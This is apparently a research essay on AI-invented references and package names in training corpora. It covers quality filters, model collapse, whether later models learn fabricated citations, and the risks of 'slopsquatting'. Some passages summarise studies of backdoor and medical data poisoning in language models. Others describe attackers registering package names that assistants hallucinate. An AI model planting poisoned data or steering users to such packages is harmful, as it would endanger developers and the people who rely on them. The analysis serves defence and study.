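*It's All Training* (2026) used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to score 100 English documents from each of several corpora for educational value. SYNTH, a corpus written entirely by models, averaged 2.23, while a corpus of Wikipedia articles averaged 1.64. SYNTH's documents may really be more educational, since its makers designed them to teach models. But the result shows that AI text can pass as high-quality material.

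Another popular filter, from the DCLM corpus, may have a similar bias. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), the filter's developers used text written by language models as examples of good data and ordinary web pages as examples of bad data.

A filter that slightly favors AI text can noticeably change a corpus. Suppose a filter keeps 8% of human pages and 12% of AI pages. If AI pages made up 24% of the crawl, they would make up 32% of the filtered corpus.

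None of these classifiers looks up references. The FineWeb-Edu classifier processes only 512 tokens at a time, a few hundred words, so it misses the reading list at the end of a long tutorial unless a developer feeds it the tutorial in pieces. A polished tutorial with an invented reading list is therefore likely to pass, and may score higher than a rough but accurate forum post.

### Textbooks written for models

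Some developers add AI-written text to training data on purpose. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023) describes an early example, a small model that performed well after training on a mixture of textbook-quality data and synthetic textbooks. In 2024, Hugging Face released Cosmopedia, a large collection of textbooks, articles and stories written by the model Mixtral. Nobody seems to have published how many references Cosmopedia contains or how many of them are invented.

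Other developers have models rewrite existing pages. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters remove about 90% of the data, which leaves too little for very long training runs. They combined several classifiers to keep more pages and added rewritten versions of existing text. Rewriting is less likely to produce invented references than writing from memory, because the model can work from the original, but it can still add false details. When Allen-Zhu and Li had a model write 40 versions of each artificial biography, it added many irrelevant details, usually different ones each time.

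Invented references should be easier to prevent and find in synthetic textbooks than on web pages. The developer knows which model wrote each book, when, and from what prompt, and can tell the model not to cite anything or give it a list of real records to cite from. The developer can also check every reference before adding a book to the corpus, but these advantages only help if somebody looks for invented references.

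### Removing invented references instead

Developers remove AI text and invented references for different reasons. They may remove AI text to avoid model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose rare information, even if that output is true. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) lists detectors that make synthetic data more human-like separately from methods that check it for errors.

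The million-page example shows how little the two goals overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the AI pages and 0.2% of the human pages contain an invented reference. That makes 2,400 AI pages and 1,520 human ones. The assumed detector removes 2,160 of these AI pages and about 30 of the human ones, leaving 1,730 pages with an invented reference, or 44% of the original number. People wrote most of those 1,730 pages. Of the 231,200 pages that the detector removed in total, 99% had no invented reference.

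Checking references directly avoids this waste. For papers, a developer can download a scholarly index and compare every citation in the corpus with it. Zhao and colleagues' audit of 111 million references shows that this is feasible on a large scale. It also shows that comparing titles misses references that combine a real title with invented authors, and that a real work missing from the index looks the same as an invented one.

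As in the audits, most of the flagged references would probably be real, but no one would review them before the filter deleted them. Deleting a few mentions of a famous paper does little harm because hundreds of other pages cite it. But works missing from indexes tend to be obscure, and a deleted reference may be the corpus's only mention of one. The filter would then make models worse at recalling obscure works, which they already recall least well.

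Developers can reduce this damage by choosing a response that fits the evidence:

- If a reference is certainly invented, delete the reference and the claim that depends on it, and keep the rest of the page.
- If a reference is only unmatched, keep it and add a label, as in the experiments with site names. Nobody seems to have tested such a label on references.
- If an entry points to a real work but has a few wrong details, replace them with those in the index.

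Package names are easier to check because each registry has a complete list. A developer can extract every install command, look up the package it names, and compare the package's creation date with the page's capture date. Import names need separate treatment, as Churilov's corrected audit showed. A package that a registry has removed can also look invented, so the developer needs old copies of the list.

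A list of known inventions, such as the names from Churilov's tests, would be even simpler to apply. But a filter that deleted every page containing `react-codeshift` would also delete Eriksen's warning about it. A better filter would remove the name only from instructions to install or run it.

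## Testing whether a later model learns an invented reference

Finding an invented reference in a published corpus with a string search doesn't show that a model trained on that corpus will repeat it. Zhao and colleagues predict that "tomorrow's models will learn today's hallucinations", because developers often train on the open-access papers that contain them. The only evidence they cite is a study of model collapse, which measured how well models predict ordinary text and did not count references.

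Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- The reference is in the corpus.
- A model has learned the reference, which means that training on those pages made the model more likely to produce it.
- The model performs worse as a result. For example, it invents a larger share of its references than an otherwise identical model.

Each claim can be true without the next. A model can train on a page that contains `react-codeshift` and never produce the name. It can also learn the name from Eriksen's article and correctly warn users that the package was invented.

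### Comparing an invented name with decoys

To test whether a model has learned an invented reference, researchers can compare two models from the same developer, one trained before the reference first appeared and one trained after. They give both models the same opening text, with web search turned off, and record the probability that each continues with the reference. For `react-codeshift`, the opening could be a request for a command that updates old React code, followed by `npx`. The older model's data would have to end before 17 October 2025, the date of the skill file. Researchers should write the opening themselves, because a sentence copied from the skill file would only test whether the model can recite that file.

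A higher probability in the newer model isn't enough. That model may have trained on more text about React tools and give a higher probability to every name of this kind. The researchers therefore also need decoys, which are invented names of similar form and length that appear in neither model's data. Each decoy should have about the same probability in the older model as the name under test. The measure of learning is then:

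gain = [ℓ_new(r) − ℓ_old(r)] − average of [ℓ_new(d) − ℓ_old(d)] over all decoys d

Here r is the invented reference, and ℓ is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a name.

Suppose the older model gives `react-codeshift` a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the newer one gives it 1 in 50, a twentyfold rise. If the typical decoy's probability doubles, the name's probability has risen by a factor ten times as large, and the gain is ln 10, or about 2.3. With 99 decoys, a name that the newer model hasn't learned, and that is otherwise like the decoys, has a 1% chance of rising more than all of them.

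The researchers should also read some full answers, because a model that learned the name from Eriksen's warning may not recommend the command.

Two generations of a commercial model differ in much more than their training data, and few companies publish enough about that data for anyone to date it exactly. A better experiment would train two copies of an open model on the same text, adding the pages that contain the reference for only one copy. Nobody seems to have published either test for an AI-invented reference.

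### Producing the same name without having seen it

All five of Churilov's models invented 104 of the same package names, which suggests that a new model can produce an invented name already on the web without having learned it there. The new model may share the tendency of the older model that put the name online.

Similarly, *The Ghost Couple* (2026) found that each family of models has its own default names for invented people. Gemini used "Aris Thorne" 93% of the time and paired the name with "Lena Petrova" 37% of the time, while GPT's usual choice was "Elara Voss". Some of these names now appear on real websites. One clinic's site lists three of them as its clinical staff, with stock photographs as portraits. If a later model produces those three names, it may have learned them from the site, or it may have the same default names as the model that wrote the site.

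Such habits can come from a very small part of the training data. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examines why current models, when given little direction, keep writing stories about characters such as a lighthouse keeper called Elias. In the post-training data of the open model OLMo 3, about 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained at least one of 11 unusual words typical of such stories. Those 3,053 stories make up less than one in a million of the roughly four billion documents in the model's whole training data, yet they strongly influenced what it wrote.

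The result concerns fiction, but it suggests that an invented reference could matter more in post-training data than in a web crawl. If developers post-train a new model on an older model's answers, the older model's invented references could reach the new one without appearing on the web. Unlike a comparison of old and new models, training two copies of one model can rule out this route.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

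The closest traced case is the nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy". *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) describes how the term entered both scientific papers and language models.

The term "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have two separate origins. One is an error in scanning two papers from the 1950s, which joined "vegetative" from one column to "electron" from the next. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* shows a page from 1959 on which "vegetative" is directly opposite "electron microscopy". Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, had suggested that page as the source.

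The other is probably a translation error. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Two Iranian papers used the nonsense term in English in 2017 and 2019. By April 2025, it was in 22 papers on Google Scholar. The publisher Elsevier at first defended its use in one paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", though that paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

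Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the term by giving them snippets of the 1950s papers to complete. GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense term, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. For a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained the nonsense term, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next option. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

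The researchers compared what was known about the models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source of the term. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, they could trace it this far only because OpenAI's GPT-3 paper lists Common Crawl in the model's training data.

This is good evidence that GPT-3 had learned the term, but weaker evidence of how it did. GPT-3 is more than 100 times the size of the largest GPT-2, so some of the difference between them may come from size rather than data. The prompts came from the scanned papers, so a model that had memorised a faulty scan could complete them without treating the term as a real technique. The argument for Common Crawl relies on descriptions of the training data, not on a page found in the crawl. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could also have learned the term from more recent papers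 that used it.

The case also differs from an AI-invented source because the false term names a technique rather than a publication, and it came from human-written papers, through a bad scan and probably a mistranslation. It still shows that a meaningless phrase can pass from documents into several models and stay there.

### How often a fact has to recur

Controlled experiments give a better idea of how much repetition learning requires. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued the training of partly trained OLMo models with one billion and seven billion parameters, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either in identical form or reworded each time.

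After each step, the researchers measured the log-probability of a key phrase from the passage in the original sentence, in a paraphrase, and in a new sentence that required combining facts from the passage. Comparing the three shows whether the model learned the fact or can only recite the sentence. A test of `react-codeshift` needs a newly written opening for the same reason.

Each appearance raised the log-probability almost at once. The gain then faded as the model trained on other text, quickly at first and then more slowly. Each time the number of steps since the last appearance doubled, the model lost about the same share of the gain.

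Identical copies produced a larger gain than paraphrases, but that gain faded faster. For the original sentence, midway through pretraining, it faded at a rate of 0.25 with identical copies and 0.21 with paraphrases. By the end of the experiment, the two were at similar levels. Ten tutorials that explain an invented command in their own words may therefore teach it to a model about as well as ten exact copies, and they are more likely to remain after deduplication.

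The larger model gained more from each appearance than the smaller one. More pretraining beforehand made no clear difference.

Chang and colleagues infer that a model never learns a fact, no matter how long training lasts, if the whole gain from one appearance fades before the next. Suppose, for illustration, that the gain lasts for 100 billion tokens. A reference would then need about 150 evenly spaced appearances in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb. Tay's phantom paper, with 43 citations, would fall short even if the corpus included every page citing it.

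The threshold is extrapolated from the fading curves, and the researchers expect it to differ between kinds of fact. Appearances in a real corpus are also unevenly spaced, so a few may fall close together and reinforce each other.

### Planted falsehoods and scattered inventions

Experiments with planted text suggest that a small number of documents can be enough for a model to learn an invented reference. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers planted documents designed to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 planted documents had a similar effect in every model, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

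That seems to conflict with the threshold, since the same 250 documents are much further apart in a larger corpus. One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each appearance. Another is that a backdoor's trigger is rare in ordinary text, so little of the clean data trains the model to respond to it differently. More of the clean data counteracts an invented package name, because many pages answer the same question with a real tool's name.

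A medical experiment used text closer to ordinary false statements. Alber and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US health agency's summary of their *Nature Medicine* article. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the false text made up 0.001% of the data. Harmful completions rose by 4.8% on prompts designed to provoke them, but scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. A filter that compared the model's answers with a database of medical facts caught 91.9% of the harmful ones, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

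Invented references probably make up less than 0.001% of a typical corpus, which would be 150 million tokens in a corpus of 15 trillion. Zhao and colleagues estimate that scientific papers from 2025 contain roughly 147,000 invented references. At 50 tokens each, these come to about 7 million tokens, or a twentieth of the 150 million. The rest of the web contains others, but nobody has counted them.

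Invented references differ from deliberately planted falsehoods more in content than in quantity. People who plant falsehoods choose the message and can repeat it in every document. Most invented references have little in common, so training on one does little to reinforce another. A model is therefore unlikely to retain an invented title that appears in only one paper. Names that many people copied, such as `react-codeshift`, are exceptions and the best candidates for the learning test.

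A later model might still learn a pattern that many invented references share, even if it learns none of their titles. Zhao and colleagues found invented references on arXiv, and the real researchers named in them had published 68.8% more papers than those named in comparable real references. Training on many such references could make the model more likely to credit well-known researchers. No experiment has yet tested this.

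### The dispute over model collapse

Zhao and colleagues cite *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) for their prediction. The study describes what can happen when each model trains on the previous model's output. In early collapse, rare items disappear from the output. By late collapse, the output has little variety and no longer resembles the original data.

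Chance alone is enough to start the process. Suppose one citation in a million refers to a particular obscure paper, and a model reproduces these proportions perfectly. If it writes a million citations, the chance that none of them refers to the paper is:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

A model trained only on those citations can't recover the paper. If the cycle continues long enough, the paper will almost certainly disappear. This part of the theory predicts the loss of rare real references. It doesn't predict the spread of invented ones, though a model that has lost a real reference may invent a replacement.

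Shumailov and colleagues also prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed-size sample, then draws the next sample from that curve, the spread eventually shrinks to zero. The average drifts, and the curve's expected distance from the original data grows without limit.

The main experiment used OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters. Training it on Wikipedia text reduced its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, from 115 to 34. Each model then generated a dataset of the same size to train the next one. When none of the original text was kept, later models did worse by 20 to 28 points of perplexity. When a random 10% was kept, performance fell only slightly. By the ninth generation of one run, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

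Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that new text on the web usually adds to the old text instead of replacing it. They trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each generation of models write a new set. Error rose with each generation when the new set replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added it to all the earlier data. The amount of data can't fully explain the difference, because models trained on equally large but entirely synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly.

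They also analysed a much simpler case, in which each generation fits a linear equation to T data points with d input variables. It then uses the equation to produce data for the next generation, with new random noise of variance σ². After n generations, the expected error, beyond the noise that no model could predict, is:

Replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

Accumulating: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

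The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When data accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise shifts the fitted equation 1/i as much as it would if the batch were used alone. The error is squared, so the batch adds only 1/i² as much to it. When data are replaced, every generation adds its noise at full strength.

There is also a case in between, in which each generation trains only on synthetic data but the dataset grows in proportion to i. The terms are then 1/i, and their sum grows without limit, roughly as fast as the logarithm of n. With ten variables, 111 data points and a noise variance of 1, the three formulas give these errors:

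| Generations | Replacing | Synthetic only, growing | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how much data prevents collapse. In the linear case, growth in proportion to i is too slow for purely synthetic data. If the dataset grew in proportion to i², the terms would be 1/i² and the error would stay bounded, as it does when data accumulate.

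The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both found that models get worse when synthetic text replaces the original, and that keeping original text helps. Adding synthetic text to the original seems closer to what developers do, because they can still use old crawls. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that keeps growing, so a model can avoid collapse in their sense and still lose some rare facts. In their experiments with images of faces, error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

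Even when error stays bounded, it can be higher than necessary. In the linear case, it ends up 64% above the first generation's error. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports an earlier finding that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can perform worse than one trained only on real data, and proposes weighting the data to limit the loss in performance.

Attempts to detect collapse in existing text have been less convincing. In *Future of AI Models*, Satharasi and Iyengar (2025) tried to forecast when collapse might begin by measuring how similar English Wikipedia articles in Common Crawl were to one another from 2013 to 2025. But the similarity was already rising before the public had access to large language models, so the trend can't be attributed mainly to them. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* connects the repetitive stories about Elias, which resemble late collapse,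 to a small set of post-training examples rather than to many generations of training on AI text.

### What average error can't show about references

None of these collapse experiments counted references. Children's stories rarely cite anything, and perplexity depends on a model's average error over all the tokens in a text. Suppose references make up 0.1% of the tokens, and the average error per token is 3 on a logarithmic scale. If the error on references doubled to 6 and nothing else changed, the average would rise only to 3.003. A model could therefore get much worse at recalling papers with almost no change in its perplexity.

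A good score doesn't rule out the opposite problem either, because ordinary text hardly ever calls for a name such as `react-codeshift`. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list four phenomena that researchers have called model collapse. One of them, the amplification of errors introduced by earlier models, resembles the spread of invented references, but their experiments measured growth in average error.

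To test whether invented references make a model worse, researchers could train two copies of it, one with the references and one without, and count the fabricated references in each copy's answers. General benchmarks would be a poor substitute because they did not detect the change in Alber and colleagues' medical models.

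## Judging the harm to learners, developers and later writers

People can act on an invented reference even if no later model learns it. A developer may install the package, a student may spend an evening looking for the paper, and another writer may cite it. Some of these harms have been observed, researchers have tested others in experiments, and the rest are only argued to be likely.

### Registering invented package names

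If models often recommend a package that doesn't exist, someone can register the name and wait for people to install it. This is called slopsquatting, from "slop", slang for careless AI output. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term slopsquatting, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*. A package can run its own code on the computer of anyone who installs or loads it, and that code may steal passwords or download more malware.

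*'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers exploited names invented by AI to run code through popular AI assistants. A demonstration can't show how often criminals do the same.

Churilov has the best data on how often anyone registers such names, partly because he could compare invented names that were accidentally made public with others that he had never published. In April he privately sent the names that all five of his models had invented to PyPI's security team and a security company. The next day the list accidentally went into his public code repository, where it stayed until 7 November.

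Within about six months, people had registered one of the 104 published invented names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%). For a fairer comparison, he set 87 of the published names against 101 similar unpublished names that exactly four models had invented. People had registered none of the published names in this smaller group and two of the unpublished ones.

Publishing the list therefore had no visible effect, but groups this small are only enough to reliably detect a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%. Perhaps few people saw the list, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads.

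The purpose of most of the 25 packages is unknown. One contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22. Some may belong to researchers who reserved the names to keep attackers from using them, as Eriksen did with `react-codeshift`.

At least 23 package names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the tests. Thirteen are on npm, which now provides harmless placeholders under those names, and the ten malicious packages on PyPI are gone. The attackers may not have got the names from a model, because they also choose names that people are likely to mistype.

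### The August 2026 npm campaign

In August, security firms found hundreds of malicious packages on npm. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* attributes them to slopsquatting in its title, but its text says only that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". The Hacker News (2026) repeated that sentence.

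Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) gives a simpler explanation. The attacker seems to have automated the work and built many of the names by combining set terms, such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (buy now, pay later), with other words. A short script can do that without a language model. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026), which counts 789 packages, doesn't mention AI-invented names.

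OpenSourceMalware also suspects the August campaign grew out of one from the spring. The Hacker News describes that earlier campaign as dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package under a name that a company uses internally, so that the company's software fetches the attacker's package instead. If the August attacker chose names the same way, the names came from companies, not AI models.

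None of these reports describes asking a model for code and getting one of the package names in reply, so the campaign is an observed case of malware on npm but not of slopsquatting. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that slopsquatting played a special role in another npm campaign, whose malware stole developers' access tokens. That campaign may be a better example, but a news summary is weak evidence of how the attackers chose their package names.

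### Learners

No study seems to have measured how much invented references in a course harm the people who take it. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of text and suggests that most readers never open a source. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, 2020) found that about one in 300 page views on English Wikipedia led to a click on a reference.

Readers of AI text also rarely open its sources. In March 2025, Pew Research Center tracked Google searches by 900 US adults. When an AI summary appeared, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits. They clicked on a source in the summary only about 1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Students may open more sources, particularly if a teacher assigns the reading.

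References can affect readers who never open them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults AI-written answers to nine questions on public affairs, such as inflation and gun control. People who saw references trusted the answers more than people who saw none, and broken or invented references raised trust as much as valid ones. References raised trust most among people with less education and people who didn't work in technology. The overall increase in trust was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, so references may matter less on some subjects than the average suggests.

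A smaller experiment found that readers notice some bad references. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated the answers. Some answers had one or five citations, either to relevant web pages or to pages taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but they trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. Giving five citations instead of one did not increase trust.

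Participants saw a citation's address only when they held the mouse over it, which they did for just 10% of the answers with citations. When they looked, they tended to trust the answer less. A random page about an unrelated question is easy to spot, but an invented paper usually has a title that fits the topic, so a reading list with invented papers is probably closer to Li and Aral's experiment, in which bad references raised trust as much as good ones.

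Both experiments measured trust, not learning. Studies of chatbots that teach have measured learning, but they used false facts instead of false references. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. According to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 learners had an online textbook, web search and a small bonus for reporting problems, yet they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Learners who saw errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't.

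Another study found less damage. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 people to different kinds of feedback on twelve maths problems. Learners whose feedback always contained errors still improved more than those who got no feedback, although they took longer and were more confused. The researchers think these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result, whereas most learners in the statistics study didn't notice them.

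The drop of about 35 points in that study is a poor guide to the harm from an invented paper, because the planted errors were about the same topics as the practice problems. A tutorial can explain a method correctly and still list a paper that doesn't exist. The learner then wastes time looking for the paper and can't use it to check the explanation. An invented install command is more disruptive because the rest of the lesson may depend on it, and a beginner may assume that the mistake is their own. Neither study tested broken commands, so this claim about them is only an argument.

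### Later writers and the people they cite

Some harm to writers is already documented. Zhao and colleagues cite press reports of invented material in court filings and a government health report. They also cite reports of a University of Hong Kong professor who gave up an associate deanship after a scandal over AI-generated references. The people who published the references suffered in these cases, but the harm to other scholars is harder to see.

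One harm of invented references is misdirected credit. Authors named in them were 22% less likely than those in real references to match any researcher's profile, so many of the names are probably made up too. The names that did match tended to belong to already prominent researchers, who had more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names.

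An invented title may add little to a prominent researcher's citation count, because some large indexes seem to leave out references they can't match. But Zhao and colleagues found that the valid references in papers with suspected invented references also favoured prominent authors more than the references in similar papers did. If models recommended those valid references, they may be shifting credit on a much larger scale than the invented ones do.

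The comparison shows a lean towards prominent authors, but it doesn't prove that AI models influenced the choice of real references. The researchers matched papers by date, field and length of reference list, but apparently not by the authors' experience. Authors who cite invented works tend to have published less, and newcomers may favour famous names even without AI.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that invented references spread because writers build on the reference lists of earlier papers. Their evidence is the rise in ghost entries on Google Scholar. They didn't measure copying, and the rise could also come from models that invented the same reference independently.

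Citations of an invented work, such as the 43 citations of Tay's phantom paper, show that people cite what they haven't read, though they don't show how often writers do this with real papers. Many researchers admit to copying BibTeX entries unchecked, but they may still have read the papers carefully.

### Reasons for alarm and for proportion

Slopsquatting is cheap and easy because registering a package is free and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a first upload, according to Churilov. All five models he tested invented the same 104 names, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. An AI agent may also run an install command before anyone has read it.

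But registries already block many of the names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that under its rules, outsiders could register only 41 of the PyPI names on his original list, and the security company found that 12 of the 18 npm names were open. Invented papers are also rare in the research collections audited by İlter and by Zhao and colleagues, making up 0.14% to 1.91% of references.

Attackers also have more effective methods. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) describes an attack, also in August, on the maintainer of a popular npm package. The attackers released a program that used stolen credentials to infect the maintainer's other packages, which together had more than 1.3 billion downloads a month, compared with a few a day for `react-codeshift`.

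A course team could look up 20 packages in less than a minute at one request per second to each service. Churilov checked 2,464 names against the live registries twice at that rate, and each round took less than an hour and a half.

A lookup can confirm that a package exists, though not that it is the right one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, checked four names that a recent paper had given as examples of inventions and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDFs. That package formats text tables and was last updated in 2012, and the programmer needs `tabula-py` instead. In *Names Can Hurt*, the most frequently flagged name that did exist was `pil`, a confusion with Pillow. Mistakes like these mostly waste time, but a lookup would also pass an attacker's package.

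### Comparing the expected losses

An invented install command can matter more than an invented paper even if it's much rarer, because more people act on it and the worst outcome is far worse. For one reference in a tutorial, the average loss is:

expected hours lost = learners × share who act on it × chance of harm × hours lost by each person

Suppose a tutorial has 1,000 learners. If 1% of them look for an invented paper and each spends 15 minutes on it, they lose 2.5 hours in total. Learners usually have to run a tutorial's install commands, so suppose half of them run one that names an invented package. If nobody has registered that name, the command fails, and 500 people might lose five minutes each, or about 42 hours.

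If the name belongs to a malicious package, the harm to each of them is much greater. Sonatype advises anyone affected by the August campaign to isolate the computer, look for hidden programs, rebuild the system where necessary and then replace passwords and access tokens. It doesn't estimate how long this takes, so the table uses an assumed figure of 40 hours per person.

Churilov's data suggest that an invented name has roughly a 0.04% to 1.0% chance of becoming a malicious package within six months. The low figure counts the one name out of 2,282 known to have done so, and the high figure assumes that all 22 packages he didn't inspect were malicious too.

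| What the tutorial contains | People who act on it | Chance of harm | Time lost by each | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented paper | 10 | 100% | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Invented command, name unregistered | 500 | About 99–100% | 5 minutes | About 42 hours |
| Invented command, malicious package | 500 | 0.04–1.0% | 40 hours | 9–200 hours |

The last two rows describe the same command, so its total expected loss is about 50 to 240 hours, the same as for 20 to 100 invented papers. In a collection with ten invented papers for every invented command, the commands would still waste more time.

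The result depends heavily on how many learners look for the paper. If 10% did, one command would be equivalent to only two to ten papers. The malware row may also be too high, because it treats the package as available to every learner from the start. The typical registration in Churilov's data came about three months after he began counting. But the table counts only harm to learners. Thieves can use a developer's stolen tokens to put malware into real packages, which other people then install.

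The losses would also fall unevenly, which an average doesn't show. Even at the higher rate, only one in 100 invented commands would lead to malware, but that one could infect 500 people. The failures in the middle row are easy to notice because the first learners see an error message and can tell the author, whereas a malicious package may install without an error.
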